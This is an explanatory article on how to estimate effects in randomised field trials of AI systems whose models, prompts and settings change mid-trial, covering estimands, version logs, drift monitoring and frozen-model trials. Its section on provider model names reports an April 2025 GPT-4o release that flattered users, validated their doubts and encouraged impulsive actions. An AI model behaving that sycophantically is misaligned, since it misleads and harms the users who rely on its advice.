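# Drawing valid conclusions from field trials when the AI system keeps changing

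## What a field trial estimates when the system changes

A randomised field trial of an AI system gives the system to a randomly chosen group of real users, the treatment group, and compares their outcomes with those of a control group that doesn't get it. The control group usually carries on with whatever it was using before. A hospital might run such a trial to learn whether an AI tool cuts diagnostic errors, or a school to learn whether one raises marks.

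Field trials use a design familiar from medicine, where a tablet taken in the last month of a trial has the same contents as one taken in the first. AI systems often vary within a trial. The provider may replace the underlying model halfway through, an engineer may rewrite the system's instructions, or two sites may run it on different settings. The trial still produces a number, but someone has to work out what it estimates.

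Here, a version is one fixed state of everything that shapes the system's output: model, prompts, tools, data sources, thresholds and interface. The configuration is the part of a version that a site or user can set locally, such as an alert threshold. An update is any change from one version to another, whether or not the provider announces it. An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate.

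### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* to test Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils in English secondary schools who were revising for GCSE science, a national exam usually taken at 16. After 929 pupils took a baseline test, software randomly assigned each to either one half-hour Medly activity a week for four weeks or half an hour a week of revision with any other materials they chose. The Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and the control group 11.39, after adjustment for baseline scores, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Almost 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and the share was higher in the control group, so Harrison and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

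The argument for reading that gap as an effect of Medly relies on potential outcomes. Each pupil has a mark they would get with the system, Y(1), and a mark they would get without it, Y(0). The effect on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because a pupil either had Medly or did not. A trial can, however, recover the average effect over a group. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference between individual and average effects with twenty figures from Greek myth who might receive heart transplants. Ten would die with the operation and ten without it, so the average effect is zero, even though the operation would kill six who would have lived without it and save six who would have died.

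Random assignment makes the average recoverable. Because chance alone decides who gets the system, the two groups have, apart from the luck of the draw, the same mix of ability, motivation and everything else that bears on the outcome. In particular they have the same average Y(0). The control group's results can therefore stand in for what the treatment group would have achieved without the system. Writing E for an average over participants:

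E[Y among the treated] − E[Y among the controls] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The notation relies on two assumptions, which Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption in 1980 and which Ding (2023) explains in *A First Course in Causal Inference*. The first is that a person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment. The second is that the treatment has only one version. Writing Y(1) therefore assumes that "getting the system" is one well-defined thing with one outcome per person. If Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon and die under another, to use Hernán and Robins's example, then "Zeus's outcome with a transplant" has no single value. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding. Some mothers who start will stop within weeks and others will continue for three months, with or without supplements, so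 a baby's weight at three months "if the mother starts breastfeeding" depends on which of these follows. The ambiguity also makes it hard to predict whether a result will carry over to a new setting.

Using several versions of a system in a trial isn't a problem if they all lead to the same outcome. Epidemiologists call this condition treatment variation irrelevance, and it can hold for one outcome but not another. For example, a redesigned menu might leave a tool's effect on errors unchanged but add ten seconds to every task.

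### What changes while a trial runs

An AI product has many parts, and a change in any of them can alter what users receive. The provider may replace the model. Someone may edit the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) or add to the documents the system draws on for its answers. A hospital may lower the score at which an alert fires, which catches more cases but interrupts staff more often. Designers may rework the interface, and the safety filters that block certain requests or replies may become stricter or looser. Training or practice can also make the same software more useful to its users. User training is not part of the version as defined above, but it can change the version's effect.

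People who run trials encounter these changes in practice. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, approached 53 people and interviewed 16 researchers who had run, or were then running, studies of how large language models affect human performance. The semi-structured interviews took place in July and August 2025, and two annotators coded each transcript independently. The interviews covered 16 studies, including 15 randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. One interviewee had designed an experiment when the publicly available models could run code and install Python tools, but later saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer access the earlier snapshot. The interviewee said that a three-month study spanning such an unnoticed change compares apples and oranges. The sample is small and mostly American, and only one interviewee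 worked at an AI company. The interviews show that silent updates happen and trouble experienced researchers, but they cannot establish how often an update changes a result.

Published trials have seldom given readers enough information to check whether the system changed. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* (Tønning, Kessing and colleagues, 2019), a review that predates the current generation of AI, examined 27 randomised trials of treatment by smartphone. The treatments lasted between 3 and 52 weeks, long enough for an app to change, but only one trial gave any information about technological updates.

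A software patch does not always create a new treatment. Harrison and colleagues separate the technology (model and interface) from the teaching functions it performs, such as adaptive practice and diagnostic feedback, and from the educational purpose behind those functions. The technology changes quickly, the functions more slowly and the purpose hardly at all. In their own trial, use of the system also varied in ways that no software log would record. Of the six teachers who returned a survey, two set Medly as homework and four used it in lessons, and four had attended a training session. A change matters if it affects the outcome under study, which is an empirical question.

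### A running example

A hypothetical trial tests, over two periods, a tool meant to reduce errors in a routine task. The treatment group uses version A throughout period 1, and the provider replaces it with version B for the whole group at the start of period 2. Each participant enrols in only one period, so no one uses both versions. Participants have an equal chance of being assigned to the treatment or control group.

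| | Period 1 (version A) | Period 2 (version B) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without the tool | 20% | 16% |
| Error rate with the tool | 18% | 10% |
| Errors the tool prevents | 2 points | 6 points |

The error rate among people without the tool fell from 20% to 16%. This is a time trend, a change that would have happened anyway, perhaps because the cases became easier or the staff more experienced. A manager who looked only at the tool's users would see their error rate fall from 18% to 10% and might credit the update with all eight percentage points.

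If equal numbers enrol in the two periods, the control group's overall error rate is 18% and the treatment group's is 14%, so the estimated effect of the tool is 4 errors prevented per hundred tasks. If recruitment starts slowly and 80% of participants enrol in period 2, the rates become 16.8% and 11.6%, and the estimated effect rises to 5.2. This 30% increase comes entirely from the timing of recruitment, since both versions of the tool, the people and the task are the same in each case.

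### The theory of treatments with several versions

Both 4 and 5.2 are correct answers to slightly different questions. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) identifies these questions. Its main example is a hospital where any of three surgeons may perform an operation. The paper writes Y(1, k) for a patient's outcome if surgeon k operates, so each patient has three well-defined potential outcomes with surgery and one without it.

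One could then study each surgeon as a separate treatment, rather than surgery in general. VanderWeele and Hernán give two reasons to still consider the general effect. First, the data may not record who operated. Second, the general effect may be what people need to know to make a decision. A patient can often choose whether to have the operation but not who performs it, and a health service cannot send every patient to its best surgeon. Similarly, a school can often choose whether to subscribe to a tutoring platform but not which version its students use.

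So they add another variable, the version a person would receive if treated. Call it K. Everyone has a K, including people in the control group. In the running example, anyone who enrols in period 2 has K = B whichever group they land in. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that the ordinary comparison of treated with untreated people estimates

E[Y(1, K)] − E[Y(0)],

the average outcome if everyone got the treatment, each in the version that would have come their way, minus the average outcome if nobody did. The analyst needs no record of versions for this. Without randomisation there is a catch, because anything that influences both who gets treated and which version they get will bias the comparison. In a numerical example of theirs, a health plan steers patients towards surgery and also towards a particular surgeon; the true effect is 0.286, and an analysis that ignores the plan gives 0.271.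 Random assignment removes the catch, since nothing but chance influences who gets treated.

Sorting participants by their K turns the result into a formula. Let p_k be the share of participants whose version is k, and let Δ_k be the effect of version k on those participants, the average of Y(1, k) − Y(0) among them. Then

mixed-version effect = p_A Δ_A + p_B Δ_B + … = Σ p_k Δ_k, where the shares add up to 1.

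If Δ, the number of errors prevented, is 2 early in the trial and 6 late, then enrolling equally in both periods gives an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Enrolling 20% early and 80% late gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2.

The same weighted sum, with periods in place of versions, appears in work on platform trials, where several treatments enter and leave over time while sharing a control group. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change in recruitment speed alone can change the estimand. It also shows how much the result depends on the choice of weights. In one of its simulations, a treatment has an effect of 1 in its first period and 4 in its second. Each period enrolls 100 patients, but in the second a third of them go to a rival treatment. Weighting the periods by all enrolled patients gives an average effect of 2.5.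 Weighting by only the patients assigned to the treatment or its control gives 2.2, and using only the latest period gives 4. A standard regression that assumed one constant effect returned about 2.2 whichever of the three the analyst wanted, so an analyst who doesn't choose the weights gets the ones the software applies.

Percentage-point differences average in this way, but odds ratios do not. The odds of an error are the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one. In the running example, version A multiplies those odds by 0.88 and version B by 0.58. Averaging the two with equal weights on the usual logarithmic scale gives 0.72, whereas computing the odds ratio from the overall rates of 18% and 14% gives 0.74. The gap is small here but can be larger elsewhere, which is a good reason to report the main result in percentage points when updates are expected during a trial.

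The formula also assumes a plain contrast between having the system and not having it. Replacing that contrast with an amount, such as hours of use, creates a further problem. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a treatment adds up different ingredients, the estimated effect of "one more unit" can give some ingredients negative weight, even under random assignment. The cause is what the paper calls incongruent comparisons, such as comparing a participant who had three hours on version A with one who had four hours on version B. Their totals differ by one hour, but moving from the first to the second removes three hours of A and adds four of B. In the paper's application, on children's weekly hours of homework, music, sport and other activities, such comparisons carried at least 30 to 40% of the weight in some estimates, and estimates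 that left them out were roughly twice as large. The paper also warns that apparent variation between subgroups of people may be variation between versions. In the running example, late enrollers benefit three times as much as early ones, and an analyst without a record of versions could easily conclude that late enrollers are more responsive people.

### Four estimands and the decisions they serve

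A trial of a changing system could aim at any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Who is compared | In the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version effect | People given one particular version, and people given none | 2 points for A, 6 for B | Whether to adopt a version that will stay available |
| Mixed-version effect | The average of the version effects, weighted by how many participants met each version | 4 or 5.2 points, depending on enrolment | Whether the tool did good during the trial, taken as a whole |
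| Update effect | People given the new version, and the same kind of people given the old one at the same time | Unknown; 4 points if A had kept its effect | Whether to install an update, postpone it or undo it |
| Policy effect | People always given whichever version is current, and people given none, over a stated stretch of time | 4 points over the two periods, if equal numbers do the task in each | Whether to sign a contract under which the provider updates at will |

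Estimating the version effect requires matching each version with the right controls. VanderWeele and Hernán show that an analyst who knows which version each person received can estimate the effect of a single version, provided that people who received different versions are comparable after adjustment for known differences. In the example, comparing period 2 users with concurrent controls, meaning controls who enrolled while version B was being assigned, gives an estimate of 6 points. Using controls from period 1 would give 10, because the estimate would include the time trend.

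The update effect is harder to estimate because no one in the example used version A in period 2. Subtracting one version effect from the other gives 6 − 2 = 4 points, which is right if A would still have prevented 2 errors per hundred tasks in the new conditions. But A may instead prevent one error in ten, which also fits period 1, where it took the rate from 20% to 18%. In period 2 it would then have prevented only 1.6 of 16 errors per hundred tasks, and the update effect would be 4.4 points. The trial has no data that could show which is right. Effects do change when background rates change. Bofill Roig and colleagues give an example in which a treatment's odds ratio for each patient stays the same, yet the treatment raises the probability of the outcome by 14.8 points averaged over its two periods and by 12.7 in the later one, only because more of the untreated patients reach the outcome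 by then. Measuring an update effect without assuming how the old version would have performed requires some people to keep that version while comparable people receive the new one.

The policy effect equals the mixed-version effect when trial participants meet the versions in the same proportions as the people the policy will cover, but the proportions often differ. Suppose a hospital handles the same number of cases in both periods, but the trial there enrolled 80% of its participants in period 2. The trial's estimate is 5.2 points, while the hospital's gain from supplying whichever version was current across both periods was 4. The term "policy" comes from VanderWeele and Hernán, who use it for a treatment together with the rule that assigns its versions, and use "regime" for a treatment in one given version. They conclude that a statement like "treatment is on average better than control"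 always refers to the rules for assigning versions at the time of the study, and that it can be true even if some version of the treatment does worse than some version of the control.

A buyer's contract covers future use, but there is no Δ_C yet for next year's version C. Bofill Roig and colleagues note that an average over the trial period does not automatically predict the effect on future patients, because the trial did not observe future dates. They suggest that the most recent period may be the most relevant for decisions about the near future, which in the example means quoting 6 points rather than 4. This is sensible if B is likely to stay for a while and later versions are unlikely to be worse, but those are judgements about the provider that are not based on the trial data. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a related confusion in safety work, where studies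 measure how well people perform with an AI system today, but the people who commission them often want to know how well users will perform after a few years of practice.

Constant updating can also have effects that no single version would have alone. Staff who are used to version A must unlearn some habits when B replaces it, and may do worse for a time than staff who start on B. The running example avoids this because each participant uses only one version. VanderWeele and Hernán's results cover treatments received at one point in time, and they left treatments that vary over time to later research. In a long trial with the same users throughout, the outcome depends on the sequence of versions, so the simple sum over versions is an approximation.

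### Updates that reach everyone and updates that do not

Methodologists classify the ways a study can mislead by the kind of validity affected. A study has internal validity if the difference between the groups was caused by what the treatment group received. It has construct validity if the treatment and outcome studied are the ones the researchers name in their conclusions. It has external validity if a sound result also holds for other people, places and times.

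Paskov and colleagues mainly distinguish updates by who receives them. If the provider replaces the model for every treated participant on the same day, as in the running example, the treatment and control groups remain comparable and the trial may still be internally valid. But the result is now the effect of access to a changing system over certain months, so a report that presents it as the effect of one named model has a problem of construct validity. Treated participants may instead use materially different versions at the same time, because the update reaches some accounts before others or because sites choose their own configurations. Paskov and colleagues class this as a threat to internal validity, since treated participants no longer receive one consistently defined treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines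 presented at a workshop on AI governance, lists model updates during a study among the threats to internal validity without making this distinction. It recommends pinned versions, which the provider keeps available and unchanged under a fixed identifier.

The theory of multiple versions supports a narrower warning. Suppose that in period 2 the keener sites switch to version B while the others stay on A, and that every site randomises its own participants to the tool or no tool. The overall comparison of treated with control participants is not biased by the uneven exposure, and it estimates a mixed-version effect with weights set by the sites' choices. The comparison between versions is confounded, because the sites on B are keener than the sites on A and probably differ in many other ways. Paskov and colleagues are right about any trial whose conclusions mention particular versions, and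 most readers will want such conclusions.

The overall comparison also has weak points. If a new version refuses more requests, some treated participants may leave the study, and those who remain will no longer match the controls. If the share of people assigned to the tool rises as better versions arrive, as in a staged product release, pooling the data without adjusting for time mixes the time trend into the estimated effect. Control participants may also use the AI on their own. One interviewee expected this to be much more common than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't obtain the drug. An update to a publicly available chatbot may therefore change outcomes in both groups.

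Changes to the system can reduce a trial's external validity even when nothing goes wrong inside the trial. Harrison and colleagues call the changes between the start of an evaluation and its publication "intervention drift", and note that an estimate can remain sound for the version studied while becoming steadily less informative about the version in use. Freezing the system during the trial does not prevent this if the provider has released a newer version by the time the results appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends reading each finding as evidence about one specific set-up. It proposes a standard sentence for reporting the finding, with slots for the population, the AI access that people were assigned, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The slot for AI access takes a product name and version number if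 the system is fixed, but in the running example it would have to read something like "the version current on the day of enrolment, A for the first half of participants and B for the second".

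## Recording which version each person received

To estimate the effect of version B, an analyst has to know who used it. In the running example, the date is enough to determine this, because the provider moved the whole treatment group from A to B on the same day. If an update reaches some users before others, or arrives unannounced, the trial needs a log of which version each person received.

The log has one row for every output the system produces, with the participant's study number, the time and a description of the version used. Outcomes are in a separate file under the same study numbers, so joining the two files shows which version came before which outcome. If an outcome belongs to a single task, such as an error in reading one scan, the relevant record is the row for that task's output. If it comes after a month's use, as an exam mark might, the relevant record is the whole sequence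 of versions the participant used.

Control participants never use the system, so they leave no rows in its logs, but they still need a version label. The label is the version they would have received if treated, which VanderWeele and Hernán call K. A trial can record it by noting, at each enrolment, which version that person's site was running. Without that note, an analyst cannot identify the concurrent controls needed to estimate a version's effect.

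### The fields of a version log

| Field | What to store | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The full dated identifier, the generation settings and the route (app, API or cloud platform) | A new model behind an old product name |
| Prompt hash | A short code computed from the standing instructions, with the full text kept once elsewhere | A one-line edit to the system prompt |
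| Tools and data | The release number of each tool and a dated copy of the documents the system searches | A new guideline among the documents |
| Threshold | The cut-off in force and the raw score | A hospital lowering its alert level |
| Interface build | The build number of the app or web page | A redesigned warning box |
| Site | The site and its local configuration | One clinic adding its own instructions |
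| Time | Date and time, with time zone | A fault that the provider admits to weeks later |
| Display | Whether and when the output reached the screen | Alerts that arrived after the decision |

A hash is a code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Comparing hashes can show that two participants had different prompts but not how the prompts differed, so researchers also have to keep the full text.

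Generation settings matter because they can change a model's behavior considerably. Temperature, for example, controls how random the choice of each word is. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency medicine cases at five temperatures. When the cases included physical examination findings, the model's leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. The average number of distinct diagnoses across repetitions rose from 4.5 to about 26.

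*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of this kind for TrialGPT 2.0, which suggests clinical trials a patient might join. The team tested the system on 27 live cases at a cancer centre in Illinois between February and July 2026. The list of available trials changed every week, so each review used the list current that day. The team also recorded the code version, prompt version, model, generation settings, search settings and local rules for ranking trials. TrialGPT 2.0 scores each trial out of 100 and labels those above 90 "Highly Recommended". Keeping the raw score lets an analyst work out later which labels a cut-off of 85 would have changed.

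### Assigned, served and acted-on versions

The assigned version is the one a participant should receive under the trial's allocation or the release schedule. The served version is the one that produced the output. The acted-on version is the one whose output the person used to make a decision. These are often the same, but they can differ if a request goes to the wrong server, a user changes a default setting or a doctor ignores a suggestion. For example, TrialGPT 2.0 suggested 339 clinical trials for 27 cases, and the clinicians selected 45 of them. Fang and colleagues recorded the source of each of the 54 final recommendations, so they could show that 37 came from the system alone, 9 from the routine search alone and 8 from both.

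The main analysis should normally group people by assigned version, because assignment is the only one of the three that researchers can randomize. What a person is served may depend on how they work, and what they act on depends on their judgement. For example, a fault might occur only when a user returns to a session after an hour away. People who leave sessions open probably have different tasks from people who finish in one sitting, so comparing people who encountered the fault with people who didn't would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of their tasks.

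Recording which version each person was served helps explain a result. Suppose that version B prevents 6 errors per hundred tasks when it works, but 16% of requests reach a faulty server and get no benefit. Assigning people to B then prevents 0.84 × 6, or about 5, errors per hundred tasks. An analyst with no record of what was served would conclude that B is slightly less effective than it is when it works.

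### Why the provider's model name is not enough

A product name can cover several models. Ko and colleagues point out that "GPT-4" might mean gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo or gpt-4o, which perform differently. They add that a web interface may include hidden instructions or web browsing that are absent when the same model is used through the API (the direct connection for programmers).

In April 2025 the name GPT-4o covered several versions within a week. OpenAI began releasing a new model under that name in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A trial that recruited throughout that week could have enrolled people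 on the old model, the new one, the new one with an edited prompt and the old one again. During the release and the withdrawal, two people using ChatGPT at the same time could have had different models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not announce the update proactively because it expected a fairly subtle change. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024.

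Responses can also change while the model stays the same. In April 2024 Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered complaints about Claude 3 by explaining, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison republished, that every server loads the same model file, which never changes, and runs the same software. But in August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded Claude's responses. One was a routing error that lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another fault corrupted the output of some servers, and the third came from a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

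*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the technical report that Sam McAllister wrote for Anthropic, describes a routing error that initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud platform the error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Two trial sites could therefore have logged the same model name on the same day but had very different exposure to the error because they bought access through different companies.

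Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that caused further trouble for Claude Code in 2026. The company first lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering. It then introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. The dates below are for someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout and left the settings alone.

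| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Bug discarding earlier reasoning | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

That makes at least five set-ups under one model name. Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in the product at the time, but it published the full account nine days after Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported users' complaints on 14 April. A trial team that had stored times and build numbers could have gone back and marked the affected rows.

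### Using test questions to detect unannounced changes

A trial team can also check for changes itself. Before the trial, it writes a fixed set of test questions. It submits them on a schedule, perhaps every night, with the same settings, and compares the answers with those from the start of the trial.

The monitor should send its questions by the same route as the participants' requests. The 2026 changes affected Claude Code but not the API, so a monitor that queried Opus 4.6 through the API would not have detected them. Detecting a fault that affects few requests also takes many questions. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, a monitor needs about 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. If 16% do, it needs 18. Because the routing was sticky, each request would have to come from a fresh session to count as independent.

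The questions must also cover whatever might change. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's tests and a trial release to a small number of users generally looked good, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers did feel that the model was slightly off. Anthropic tested for several weeks without detecting the effect of the instruction to be brief, and found it only after running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A tutoring trial should therefore include questions that test how the tutor responds to a wrong answer, as well as questions with a right answer.

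A harder problem is that language models answer partly at random, so some answers will differ from one night to the next when nothing has changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real change from this noise in a preregistered study, fixing the main hypotheses before collecting any data. The study compared two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question 10 times. Cacioli then borrowed a measure from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether one patient has really improved:

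reliable change index = (p₂ − p₁) / S

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers the old and new models gave to one question, and S is the typical size of a difference caused by noise alone. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 from Qwen 2.5 to 3. Most questions showed no reliable change (79% for Llama and 72% for Qwen), largely because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong. Among the 652 questions that could show a change for Qwen, 47% improved and 39% got worse, so the small average gain was the net result of large changes in both directions. Qwen got worse in law and Llama in physics. The Qwen figures are safer to rely on because Cacioli's breakdown for Llama is inconsistent. The paper reports that 34% of the Llama questions that could show a change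 improved and 28% got worse, which makes 62%, but it also gives the total as 45%.

Asking each question once was a poor substitute for repeated sampling. Cacioli compared the Llama results with a single run of each model at temperature 0. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. They flagged 329 questions as changed, and 83 of those flags (25%) were false, judged by the repeated runs. Some of the disagreement may come from the temperature, which was 0.7 in the repeated runs.

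The index too often classifies chance differences as reliable changes on questions of medium difficulty. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 10 runs will differ by two or more correct answers about 50% of the time, and in both of Cacioli's comparisons a difference of two was enough to count as reliable. This happens because the index uses one value of S for all questions, and the many questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong lower that value. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports that estimating the noise separately by difficulty classified even more changes as reliable. The Qwen result probably holds despite this problem, since 84% of the changed questions moved by at least four answers in ten. Even on a question the model gets right half the time, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 12% of the time.

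A trial team can avoid relying on the formula by running the whole set several times on a pinned version and counting the questions whose results appear to change even though the system has not. It can then investigate only when a later run clearly exceeds that number. If the system did change, it changed between the last normal run and the first abnormal one, and the analyst can use those dates to divide participants.

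### When an edit makes a new version

If the definition of a version is taken literally, correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt creates a new version. Versions this narrow can each have too few people to learn anything from. The trial list in TrialGPT 2.0 changed weekly, or about 26 times during a six-month evaluation with 27 cases. Treating each list as a separate version would have left roughly one case per version.

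Fang and colleagues chose a looser rule, under which any substantive change to the model, the prompts, the search module, the trial list or the ranking rules makes a new version that each site should test again before clinical use. This keeps the number of versions manageable, but they do not define "substantive". They evidently did not count the weekly updates to the trial list as substantive, although the trial list is one of the components the rule names.

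Judging an edit's importance by its size is risky. Anthropic's instruction to be brief was two sentences long, and the company released it after weeks of testing had found no problem. The safest approach is to log a separate hash for every edit and group the hashes into versions for the analysis. An analyst can later merge two hashes if the edit between them proves trivial, but cannot separate two versions logged under one number. The team should settle the grouping rule before anyone sees the outcomes, so that it cannot choose the grouping that makes the system look best.

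### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals expect trial reports to follow a checklist called CONSORT. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items for AI, known as CONSORT-AI. A companion list, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols. Under one CONSORT-AI item, reports should state which version of the algorithm the trial used. The explanation adds that authors should state whether earlier supporting studies used the same version and whether it changed during the trial, and if so what changed and why. Other items cover changes made at individual sites and how the output contributed to decisions, including any departure from the protocol. Together, these items touch on the assigned, served and acted-on versions but don't use those terms.

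The CONSORT-AI group discussed systems that keep learning from new data but left them out because it knew of no tangible examples in healthcare. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, expected later editions to cover such systems. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the parent checklist, but CONSORT-AI still extends the 2010 edition. In October 2026 Ko and colleagues were still assessing trials against the 2020 CONSORT-AI text and calling for an extension to cover generative AI.

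Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine, published between 2022 and early April 2026, with 24,150 participants in all. Only 17 reports (23%) fully met the version item, 20 (27%) gave the system prompt and 9 (12%) cited CONSORT-AI. The 23% is low partly because reports had to meet every applicable requirement of the item, so a report that named an exact model but did not mention whether it changed would not have counted. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI did no better on this item than the rest.

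The reviewers think better compliance would not be enough, because a report can name its model precisely and still leave out most of what shaped the output. They want reports to state the model and any auxiliary components, the dates of use, the method of access, the system prompt and the generation settings. All 23 reports of tools for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with 6 of the 38 reports of tools for patients and the public.

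## Freezing the system and repeating the trial

The simplest way to know which version every participant received is to give them all the same one. The team pins one version, turns off automatic updates and changes nothing until the last outcome has been recorded. The mixed-version effect then has only one term, so the ordinary comparison of treatment and control groups estimates the effect of that version.

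### What a team can hold still

A team can freeze most of a version on its own. It can keep the system prompt, the thresholds and the interface in its own code, copy the documents the system searches, and request the model by its dated identifier. But the model usually runs on the provider's servers, and the provider decides when to retire it.

On its *Deprecations* web page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks. The company reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and notice can fall short in other cases too. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the last general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots (pinned copies of the model) on 14 January 2027, only three months later.

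Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice before a model is retired and lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. In early December 2026, that date was 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, but it had already passed for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic gave notice in the first week of a four-month trial using Haiku 4.5, the trial would lose its model about halfway through. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they sell, so two sites in one trial could lose the same model at different times. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

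Providers also withdraw individual features and settings. OpenAI scheduled its prompt storage service to close on 30 November 2026, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature. A trial team should therefore keep its prompts in its own files and pin the API version along with the model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't depend on a provider's timetable.

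Some changes are unavoidable. Nobody should leave a security hole open for months to keep the system unchanged for a comparison, and in two of the trials described below, faults in the medical records software had to be repaired midway. People who use a tool every day also change, because they get better at using it, or learn from it and need it less.

### One snapshot in two Nigerian clinics

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen model at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who train for three years and often work where there is no doctor, saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. The model commented on the draft, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic independently examined the same patient, provided the treatment, and later rated the draft and final plans,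 labeled only A and B.

Every draft went to the same model snapshot, o1-mini-2024-09-12, between 30 January and 26 May 2025, according to the study's entry in the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The team had developed the prompt in earlier pilots, and the paper includes it in full.

Each patient has a plan from before the AI's advice and one from after it, so the effect is estimated as the difference between two plans for the same person. Changes in the mix of patients over the four months therefore cannot bias the estimate. However, the difference also includes the benefit of workers reconsidering their plans, because no group revised their plans without advice.

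The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported after 95% of consultations that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the AI's advice, well within the range of chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per hundred patients.

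Laboratory results were similar. The AI's advice led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, with one positive result in each group. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of them negative. A worker dropped the one positive test by mistake, even though the AI had advised confirming the result before treatment.

Three academic doctors who saw only the written notes judged the revisions more favourably than the clinic doctors did. They reviewed 59 patients, chosen because the clinic doctors had given extreme ratings, and found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. For the same patients, the clinic doctors' ratings showed a drop of 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more value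 in the extra care the AI recommended.

High blood pressure also shows a drawback of freezing. The prompt instructed the model to address it only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. Yet the sample reply in the paper, for a patient with a joint problem, begins with advice to the worker to recheck and manage her blood pressure. A product team could have edited the prompt the same day, but in a frozen trial the behaviour stays and its effects, good or bad, count towards the result.

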